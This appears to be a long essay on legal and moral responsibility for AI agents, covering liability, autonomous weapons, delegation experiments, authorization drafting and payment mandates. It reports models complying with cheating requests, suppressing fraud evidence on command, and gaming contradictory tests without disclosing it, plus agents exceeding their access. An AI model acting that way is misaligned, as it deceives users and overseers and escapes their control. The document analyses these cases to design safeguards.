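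On this account, neither the company nor the model's developer can reduce what it owes the owner by naming the other. But if both owe her an answer, each may tell her to ask the other, and this could go on for months. She should be able to start with the company, because it chose the class of accounts to close, agreed to look after her files, and has the logs. If the model was defective, the company is also much better placed than she is to take that up with the developer.

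Some of these replies are stronger than others when the deployer has chosen only a class of actions. The decision to deploy is the strongest basis for holding the deployer responsible, because that decision was about the class. Ordinary blame is enough when the deployer skipped precautions, but it doesn't cover the few cases in which a careful deployer's AI agent does something outrageous. In those cases, people can agree to explain what happened and repair the harm, but agreeing to do so does not make them guilty.

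### Autonomous weapons

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about weapons for longer than about office software, and the two cases have a similar structure. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when or where the weapon will strike. If the profile is the shape and heat of a battle tank, it stands in for "enemy tank", just as "no login for 12 months" stood in for "no longer wanted". A tractor that fits the profile is in the same position as the owner's account.

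One answer to Sparrow, which Schulzke gives in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is that armies already know how to spread responsibility through the chain of command. One officer might approve the profile, another might choose the area and the hour, and a third might launch the weapon. Each makes a decision that someone can examine later. This division helps only if the officer who chooses the area knows what fits the profile. If the area contains farms and she doesn't know that tractors fit, whoever approved the profile should have told her.

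Leveringhaus (2022) concludes that some of the usual objections to autonomous weapons, including responsibility gaps, do not show that these weapons differ morally from established ones. He thinks the problem with autonomous weapons at present is that they are unpredictable. If he is right, the officer's position is much like the artillery officer's, but the risk is harder to estimate.

Responsibility can also attach to a decision not to use AI. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that responsibility must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but adds that commanders may also incur moral guilt by refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. The same applies to less dramatic decisions. If clerks wrongly closed five times as many accounts as the agent, returning the work to them would give the company someone to blame,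 but more records would be lost.

Criminal responsibility for such weapons is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under its general rule, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Courts and scholars usually read this to mean that awareness that it might occur is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for a similar crime.

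The legal scholar Marta Bo argues that this mental element is a likely source of a responsibility gap. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon will seldom be aiming at civilians, but may well realize that it could hit them. A court can convict that person only if the crime covers risk-taking, such as recklessness or the German *dolus eventualis*. This gap is narrower than Sparrow's because there is a person to hold responsible for a familiar kind of fault. The difficulty is that the offense may require a more serious one. A deployer who approves a class of actions while aware of its risks would be in the same position under any law that punishes only intentional harm.

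Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of experts until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draw up elements of an agreement by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding. The group's drafts included limits on an operation's target types, area, duration and scale. Under such limits, the weapon would still choose the target, but the class would be smaller, so the person who approves it would have a better idea of what it contains.

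### Whether the AI can carry part of the blame

Ward and colleagues' 2024 test can show that software intends an outcome in a limited sense, meaning that it would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) proposes a measure of how strongly models pursue goals. It compares how well a model did on a task with how well it could have done, judging from its performance on the task's parts. Most of the models tested did not make full use of their abilities, even with prompts meant to motivate them.

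These results help explain why an agent did something, but pursuing a goal is not enough for blame. A four-year-old who hides her brother's shoes intends to hide them, but we don't treat her as we would an adult, because she doesn't fully understand why it matters. Sparrow has a stricter requirement, that the agent be one we could truly punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow also notes that a machine we could truly punish would have moral claims of its own. Sending it to war would then be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

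Even if an AI agent could deserve blame, that would be no reason to excuse the company that deployed it, if Zimmerman is right that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

Many legal rules make liability depend on intent, so a company that replaces an employee with software that cannot form intentions might escape liability for the same conduct. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for other people. They propose to judge the people who design, deploy and use these programs by objective standards, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A court would ask whether those people took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or in some areas hold them strictly liable, without looking for intent in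 the software.

This standard suits class approvals well. Under it, the company could not excuse the loss of a hospital's records by saying that its agent, unlike a clerk, had no sense that hospitals matter. If a careful clerk would have stopped to ask, the company should have arranged for the agent to stop or for someone to check.

Ayres and Balkin also mention another objective standard, under which the law presumes that actors intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what they do. That standard would be less suitable here because it would falsely imply that the company intended to destroy two owners' records a year. A standard of reasonable care can make the company pay without that fiction. Objective standards are also easier to defend for compensation than for punishment. In *R v G*, the House of Lords refused to convict the two boys for missing a risk that an adult would have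 noticed, and a deployer who honestly missed a risk could object to punishment on the same ground.

### The law in 2026

No legal system has settled how to divide liability for AI agents, but lawmakers and courts have ruled out some excuses. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes it as barring the argument that the AI itself caused the harm. The statute's wording is narrower, and it lets defendants present evidence that other people or organizations were at fault. Deployers and developers in California can therefore still blame each other.

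A German court took a similar line in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defense that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google approved the summaries as a class rather than one by one, but the court treated each as Google's own. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, so liability for all harmful ones could be very expensive. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

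Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software to avoid liability. The law could hold suppliers liable too. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it. PYMNTS explains that this theory could make the supplier directly liable along with the employers. Suppliers and deployers often agree by contract who will pay, but these contracts do not bind the customers who are harmed.

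A user's approval also has limits. In March 2026 a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court held that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The case has gone to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a user who tells an agent to "buy what I need" can approve their own purchases but not the agent's entry to someone else's system.

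Proposals in Washington have concentrated on developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration preferred the threat of lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts doubted that existing law would achieve this. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the model would be to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that existing law might make nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. During 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside organizations, and *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that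 nobody was sure who was liable.

Two proposals before Congress would answer Weil in different ways. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Trahan draft would compensate more victims, but it would also make developers pay for some harms that deployers could have prevented more easily. In the account-closing example, the developer of a general-purpose model could not have known what the company stored or whether it kept backups.

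AIhub reports that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that a further proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027 or 2028. But a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It also covers the destruction of data, provided the data was not used for professional purposes. An owner who lost family photographs because of a defective agent could therefore have a claim against its manufacturer, but the directive would not cover the loss of business accounts. The owner of the photographs would have no such claim if the agent worked perfectly and the loss came from a bad rule the company had approved.

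The table below divides responsibility by what each party could decide. One organization may appear in several rows, and a harm may have causes in more than one row.

| Element | Who usually controls it | What that party answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The class of actions | Deployer | Approving a class whose risks were not worth taking, leaving out reasonable precautions, and explaining each harmful instance to the person it affected |
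| The model's training | Developer | Careless design or testing, and known weaknesses that it did not disclose |
| The tools and access | Deployer and the tools' supplier | Giving the agent more power than the task needs, or building tools that carry out drastic acts without a check |
| The particular instruction | User | Harm the user asked for or could see coming, but not hidden faults in the class, the model or the tools |
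| The choice of instance | AI agent | Nothing in its own right; the people who left the choice to it answer for doing so |

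## Choosing whether to instruct by rule, example or goal

A deployer who hands a task to an agent must also choose how to instruct it. The company with the dormant accounts could write a rule (close every account with no login for 12 months), give the agent a few hundred past closures to imitate, or set a goal such as cutting the storage bill by a tenth. This choice can affect how well the agent does the job, and experiments suggest that it also changes what people ask for.

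### Four ways of asking for a false report

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran the 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Many of the experiments used a die-roll task, in which participants saw ten rolls on a screen, reported each one and earned a cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

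In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned either to report the die rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some of those who delegated wrote rules giving the number to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on: one honest, one with some inflated reports and one with only sixes. The rest set a goal on a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could decline it. About half delegated, whichever form the instructions took, and their results were similar to those in the first study.

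In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through an instruction in their own words | About 75% |
| Through training examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | 12–16% |

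About a quarter of the instructions people wrote in their own words asked for cheating, going by the writers' own account of what they wanted. Independent raters put the share at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests to cheat a little. Scientific American quotes a participant who hinted at cheating in a way that could be denied, telling the agent to do what it thought was right and then adding, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

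The scoring somewhat exaggerates how dishonest people were with the dial. Participants counted as honest only if they chose the extreme setting for accuracy, and moving one notch away from it earned them just four extra cents. But the pattern held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of these categories. They had not expected honesty to fall so far among people who wrote rules. A quarter of that group wrote rules that explicitly made the program report false numbers, while only about one person in twenty lied when reporting without the program.

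### Whether people knew what they were asking for

People asked for just as much over-reporting when they could preview what the program would do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether people who set the dial had failed to understand its effect. All 788 new participants used a dial, and half could preview what the program would report at each setting. Those with the preview used it, trying seven or eight settings on average, while the others tried about three. Their average setting was 4.28 on the seven-point scale, against 4.09 without the preview.

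Changing the dial's labels made a large difference. When its ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, and the share of people choosing complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%. A fifth of participants still chose the end labeled "maximize cheating".

In the original experiments, the goal was vaguer than the rules, but its name also sounded respectable, since there seems to be nothing wrong with maximizing profit in a game that pays. Some of the gap between 75% and 15% may therefore come from the goal's name rather than its vagueness.

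### Whether the agent does as it is told

Köbis and colleagues also had human and AI agents carry out people's written instructions. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents did so, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

In a second task, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out the most dishonest request, to declare nothing, 26% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 61% of the time. The full breakdown in Köbis and colleagues' working paper shows that both groups refused equally often, declaring all the income 35% of the time. But human agents declared part of the income 39% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4. People who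 receive a bad order often carry out a milder version of it, and a deployer who replaces them with software loses that protection.

The people who wrote the instructions hardly distinguished between human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax task, they wanted human agents to declare 85% of the income on average and machines to declare 83%.

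Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues then added a sentence to discourage cheating, which was either a general reminder about fairness, a statement that inaccurate reports are dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put it either in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. Any of these made GPT-4 mostly honest. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax task, the milder sentences also worked at the end of the request, except with Llama.

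Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because each task needs its own prohibition and a user who wants to cheat will not add one. Both problems are smaller for a company that approves a class of actions, because it knows the task in advance and can automatically attach the prohibition to every request its employees make.

These models are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would suppress evidence of fraud and violence when a company told them to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied nine times out of ten and GLM 4.7 every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had readily lied about dice, consistently refused. A model's behavior on one kind of dishonest request is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior on another, so a deployer has to test the model on the task it will do.

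### Goals that an agent cannot reach honestly

An agent with a goal may also cheat when nobody wants it to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. For example, one task was to write a function that identifies leap years, and a test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Code that followed the specification could not pass every test, but a model could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer only for 1900.

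Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. The user might not find out afterwards either, because GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models that cheated clearly explained the conflict in only 27% of their cheating attempts.

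In a follow-up, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams with a scripted teammate. They told the agents their work would count only if all the tests passed, and that three earlier attempts had failed. When the teammate stayed silent, 63% of the agents cheated. The share was 56% when the teammate mentioned leaving the faulty test failing and explaining why, and 66% when it said that it had cheated and that everyone did. The effects are modest, but they suggest that some agents cheat less when shown that they can honestly report failure. A deployer who sets a goal can include that option in the instruction.

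### How delegating shifts blame

People used human intermediaries to avoid responsibility long before they had AI agents. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants tended to pick the agents who gave away least, so they didn't have to tell an agent to be selfish. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its record of die-roll reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

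Delegating also protects people from blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. If the second player chose the unfair division, the losers mostly punished that player and spared the one who had delegated the choice. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues found that people judged a drug company less harshly if it raised a price through another firm than if it did so itself. This difference largely disappeared when people compared the two versions side by side.

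Observers seem to treat AI agents similarly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people about cases in which one party tells another to make money and the second decides to hack banks. When an AI instructed a human, participants rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. When the roles were reversed, they blamed the AI more than the human. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Giving an agent a human name and a friendly manner may make it easier for a company to shift blame onto it.

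Delegation does not always make people behave worse or annoy those affected. In the experiment on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group risks losing its money unless members contribute enough, people acted more generously through artificial agents. Unlike the die-roll task, that game may reward generosity, since players who hold back endanger their own money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous whether a partner had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random. They generally thought it was appropriate to delegate openly.

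All this evidence concerns how much people blame delegators, which may differ from how much blame delegators deserve. Paharia's result suggests a way to correct for the bias. Someone judging a manager whose agent drove customers away by delaying refunds can imagine a second manager who delayed them personally, and ask how the two differ. If the first manager knew what the agent was doing, the difference is small.

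### What a vague goal shows about intention

In their first study, Köbis and colleagues assigned people at random to different forms of instruction, so the groups should have been alike to begin with. About 85 in 100 people asked for some cheating when they had a dial, compared with about 25 in 100 when they had to write rules. This implies that at least about 60 in 100 would ask for cheating with a dial but not in a written rule. But we can't tell from these figures whether any particular person who asked for cheating with the dial would also have written a rule asking for it.

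It is also unclear why the 60 behaved as they did. Some may have wanted false reports and been glad not to have to say so, while others may have thought that turning up the profit was how the game was played. Engelmann's preview narrows the possibilities, because participants who saw every roll become a six and then chose that setting knew they were asking for false reports. They also intended those reports, which were their means of earning more, even if they would never have called it cheating.

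This reasoning does not apply directly to most business goals, because they can be reached honestly. In the die-roll task, misreporting was the only way to raise profit, but an agent told to cut a storage bill by a tenth might compress old files or find a cheaper supplier. The fewer honest ways there are to reach a goal, and the better the deployer knows this, the more we can infer from the goal about what the deployer wanted.

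The wording of an instruction alone seldom shows what the user intended. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead authors, points out that a log containing the request "maximize my profit" does not show whether the user had an innocent goal or was hinting at cheating. She compares the second case to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, though an honest client might say the same thing to an accountant.

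Better evidence comes from what the deployer did before and after giving the instruction. A manager might draft the rule "delay refunds for customers who cost us money", see how it looks, and replace it with the goal "reduce the number of costly customers". The draft shows that she had the method in mind, and the change suggests that she wanted the agent to use it without being told to. If no such draft exists and she stopped the agent as soon as she learned it was delaying refunds, she probably chose the goal to save effort. If she chose a goal to avoid hearing about methods, she comes close to wilful blindness.

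### What speaks for each form

Rules make improper intent easiest to see, because a deployer who wants something improper has to write it down. The quarter of participants who wrote dishonest rules show that this won't stop everyone, but it leaves a record that others can read. Rules can fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. Twitter's rule about inactive users, for example, included the accounts of people who had died. An agent can also follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. In all 103 of its cheating attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol left the test file unchanged and wrote code to get around the tests, so a rule against editing tests would not have caught it.

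Examples are useful when people can recognize a case more easily than they can define it, as with accounts that look "abandoned", but they leave the criterion unstated. Suppose the company trains its agent on 200 closures by its clerks, who happened to work mostly on free accounts. The agent might learn to close free accounts whether or not they are inactive, which the manager who approved the examples would neither have intended nor known about. Another manager could choose the same examples because she wants to get rid of free customers, and there would be no written record of her intent. Köbis and colleagues left half of the reports out of their example sets because programmers rarely read all the data they train on. The company can reduce the problem by writing down what the examples are meant to show, then testing the agent on active free accounts and inactive paid ones.

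Goals suit work whose steps nobody can list in advance, such as finding the cause of a software fault. They leave most of the choice to the agent, so the deployer has to consider the widest range of methods and will find it hardest to prove afterwards what she intended. In *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis calls for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and law enforcement.

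A deployer can keep some of the advantages of a goal by making the agent propose its methods before it acts. The manager asks for a smaller storage bill, the agent lists the kinds of action it would take, and she approves some of them in writing. She has then explicitly endorsed a method, much as if she had written the rule herself. Engelmann's results suggest that a preview will not be enough if it uses euphemisms, so the list should read "permanently delete the files of 20,000 customers" rather than "free up unused storage".

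Most people now give AI agents written instructions in ordinary language, which can combine rules, examples and goals. For the dormant accounts, the best choice is probably a rule with its reason: "Close accounts with no login for 12 months, because their owners no longer seem to want them." The company has the login dates, so the agent needs little discretion to apply the rule. The reason gives the agent grounds to stop and ask when it finds an account that somebody plainly still needs, such as a hospital's.

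## Writing the limits of an authorization

Even a rule that includes its reason, such as the one for the dormant accounts, doesn't specify how many accounts the agent may close in a day, whether it deletes the files immediately, or when the permission ends. A company that doesn't settle these points in advance may have to argue about them with a customer who has lost something.

### Seven drafting steps

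The drafter should start by describing the class by its effects, and not only by the tool the agent will use. "The agent may permanently delete the files of customers who have not logged in for 12 months" shows a reader whose files will be deleted, which "The agent may call the account-closing function" does not. People intend an act under some descriptions and not others, so the words a manager signs are good evidence of what she intended. A description by tool also covers whatever else the tool can do, such as the deletions that PocketOS's domain token allowed.

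The authorization should next state its purpose. An agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, and a stated purpose gives the agent, and anyone who later judges its actions, evidence of that. It would show, for example, that the company did not want to close the accounts of customers whom a login fault had locked out. The purpose also matters for double effect, because a company could close the same accounts to free storage or to sell people's files back to them. The purpose should only narrow the description of the approved actions, because a purpose on its own, such as "cut the storage bill", would be a goal.

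The drafter then names the acts and methods forbidden to the agent. An agent has no implied authority to do what the principal has forbidden, and a harm used as a means is harder to justify than one that is a side effect. The manager who wanted fewer costly customers could have forbidden slower service and late refunds in one line. Nobody can list every bad method, so it helps to exclude kinds of harm, such as deceiving customers or withholding their money, and kinds of access, such as using any password not issued for the task.

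The fourth step is to cap both the size of each act and the total across all acts. Recklessness depends on how much risk a person takes and why, and the risk of approving a class of actions depends on how bad one act can be and how many acts follow. A $200 limit per refund still lets an agent grant 5,000 refunds, for a total of up to $1 million. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has separate constraints for the amount of a single payment and the total budget.

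The approval should also specify when the agent must ask. A deployer who can foresee doubtful cases but doesn't plan for them is careless. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a request that looks permissible is ambiguous enough to need a human check, but they also note that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. Because an instruction to ask when in doubt fails if the model has no doubt, it is safer to name observable facts that require the agent to ask, such as a warning email that bounced.

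The sixth limit is an expiry date. Authority can lapse when circumstances change, but software may not detect this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns of "contextual drift", in which old instructions no longer fit the task or the resources that an organization has since added. A deployer's own fault also grows if it ignores a complaint, and an expiry date makes somebody read the complaints before renewing the permission.

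Finally, the approval should name the person who approved the class, since she owes an explanation to anyone harmed by an action in it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's principal, who can revoke its mandate, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. These may be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority but does not stop the program, so the approval should also name someone who can shut it down.

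### The delegation envelope

A drafter can treat a finished authorization as a delegation envelope, the set of permitted actions defined in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Software often has to infer whether an action passes the envelope's tests of meaning (σ), evidence (ε), procedure (π) and institutional authority (ι), so the paper's second definition uses probabilities:

D^α = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))}

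A is again the set of actions the agent can take, R(a) is the severity of action a, and α(R(a)) is the threshold that rises with severity.

In the paper's example, an agent rebooks a work trip after a meeting has moved. It may hold a fare without approval, and release it later, if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international itinerary.

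The same formula can sort account closures. The thresholds and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Account | Threshold | Probability that all four tests hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty profile with no login for three years | 90% | 99% | The agent closes it. |
| A photographer's account with ten years of files, where the login records have a two-month gap | 99.9% | 97% | The agent asks. |
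| A hospital's archive with no login for 13 months, where company policy leaves organizations' accounts to a person | 99.99% | Near 0% | The agent leaves it alone and refers it to a person. |

The photographer's account fails the evidence test because she may have logged in during the gap. The hospital's account fits the description exactly, but the agent has no authority over it. High thresholds are also harder to meet than they seem. If each of the four tests independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 96%.

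A weakness of the formula is that it measures how likely an act is to be authorized, not how likely it is to be harmless. It was certain that the owner who lost her records had not logged in for 12 months and that company policy allowed the closure, so the agent could have deleted her files at any threshold. The envelope protects someone like her only if the company accounts for her interests in one of the tests, for instance by requiring evidence that nobody has opened the files recently.

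The paper adds a condition for sequences of acts, because steps that are permissible one at a time may be impermissible together. For example, an institution might let the same person draft and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Limits on cumulative risk are also conditions of this kind. If the company caps closures at 10,000, the 10,001st can pass all four tests and still fall outside the approval.

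Making the existing tests stricter can only narrow the set of permitted actions, but giving the agent a new tool or role adds actions that nobody considered when approving the class. A company that connects its account-closing agent to the billing system should therefore review the whole approval, even if its wording stays the same.

A deployer can also test the wording before the agent acts. The paper defines an envelope's stability by how much the permitted set changes when someone rephrases the authorization. Suppose one wording leads the agent to list 1,000 accounts, and a paraphrase leads it to list 900 of those and 100 others. The two lists share 900 of the 1,100 accounts that appear on either, a stability of about 82%. An average that low over several paraphrases would suggest that the model, rather than the company, is making part of the selection. The paper proposes experiments on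 these ideas but reports none, so nobody yet knows how much harm such envelopes prevent.

### How software records a permission

Computer systems had ways to delegate access before AI agents arrived. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a traveler can let an online calendar read her bookings from an airline. The calendar receives a token, a piece of data that gives it limited access. The token's access scope defines that limit.

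South and colleagues propose extending this system to AI agents with three tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which links the other two. It should have an expiry time or a way to revoke it, and it can include the agent's goal, the agent's limits and an address for audit logs. A shop or bank that receives it can check whom the agent acts for instead of relying on appearances, so the doctrine of apparent authority is needed less often.

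South and colleagues separate task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. The instruction "Close inactive accounts" limits the task, while read-only access to the billing records limits a resource. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because files and databases are discrete and can be listed. Tasks are harder to define precisely. The paper therefore recommends strict resource limits as the foundation, supplemented by written instructions, to limit the damage a misled or confused model can do.

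They also suggest a way to turn ordinary language into enforceable limits. A user might write that the agent may edit the folders about "projectAlpha" but must not open the financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of folders, which the user corrects and approves. The user may miss a mistake, especially in a long list, and an attacker may try to corrupt the translation. The scheme also relies on outside services to respect the limits. A carefully worded restriction would not have protected PocketOS, because its hosting provider accepted the domain token for deletions.

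AP2's direct and autonomous modes use signed records called mandates. In the original version, a user signed a Cart Mandate for a finished basket or an Intent Mandate for a purchase the agent would make later. The Intent Mandate could include the agent's plain-language account of what it thought the user wanted. Google released version 0.2 as it handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a standard contributed by Mastercard, to develop common rules for purchases by agents.

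Version 0.2 of AP2 has a Checkout Mandate for what the user buys and a Payment Mandate for how the user pays. Each can be closed (tied to one transaction) or open (containing only conditions). In one sample, the user approves one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent finds the pair for $199 and signs the closed mandates with its own key. Other constraints can limit dates, payees and the number of repeat payments.

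AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects a model, so they treat the shopping agent itself as a possible attacker. The screen where the user signs must not contain a language model, and the merchant must check the constraints with ordinary code. A constraint that the merchant's software does not recognize counts as failed. If the merchant cannot tell whether a basket meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket personally.

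### What the records prove in a dispute

Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Verifiable Intent lets a bank or merchant check what the user approved without relying on a company's private logs. However, each kind of record settles only part of a dispute.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
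|---|---|---|
| Access scope | Which data and functions the deployer made available to the agent | Whether the deployer wanted the agent to use them on this occasion |
| Delegation token | Who authorized which agent, with what limits and until when | Whether the written limits match what that person meant |
| Closed mandate signed by the user | That the user approved this exact purchase | Whether she read it carefully |
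| Open mandate with a closed one signed by the agent | That the user approved certain conditions and the purchase met them | Whether she would have wanted this purchase |
| Receipt | That the merchant or payment processor accepted or rejected the mandate | Who should bear a loss |

AP2's original version listed the evidence that would help in common disputes. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the user signs for the basket anyway, her signature counts against her. If the agent buys something that breaks her conditions, comparing the Intent Mandate with the basket shows the mismatch. The list does not cover a purchase that meets every condition but still dismays her, such as the football boots made of kangaroo leather. This is the typical failure when people approve a class of actions, and signatures cannot resolve it because both sides agree about what she signed.

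The same document shows how much can depend on the merchant. A user asks for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000, and the merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify. It may ask her to choose, or it may sell her the cheapest, and either would be consistent with the mandate.

Version 0.2 does not specify how to settle disputes or how to store and retrieve the evidence. Existing law fills some of the gap. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and one of them skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught.

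All these authorization records suit a buyer who approves a class of actions and then bears the loss from a bad instance, but the owner of the lost records approved nothing. A signed delegation from the company to its agent would help her prove that the company ordered the closure, which hardly anyone would deny. The delegation would not show that she had agreed to the risk, and the company would probably hold the document.

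### How developers tell models to read their scope

Companies that build models also publish rules on how a model should interpret the authority it receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent working autonomously to stay strictly within a scope that the product defines or that the user or developer has agreed to, unless the user approves a change. The scope should cover which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects, such as spending time or money, are acceptable, and when the agent must check in. Every scope must also include a time at which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

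Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, considering the person's underlying goals and unstated standards. It should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked, which is much like the test for actual authority. On long tasks, it should avoid needless waiting, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse. But the constitution says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

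The constitution also says that if one agent passes on an approval it had no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. South and colleagues suggest a complementary check, in which the second agent restates the limits in a structured form for the user or the first agent to confirm.

Suppose the company's approval has no expiry date and doesn't mention hospitals. Under OpenAI's rules, the approval is incomplete, and someone should set a stopping time before the agent starts. Under Anthropic's rules, the agent could probably start but should pause before deleting a hospital's archive. OpenAI's approach reveals missing terms early but depends on people to foresee difficult cases. Anthropic's can catch a case nobody foresaw, provided the model recognizes it.

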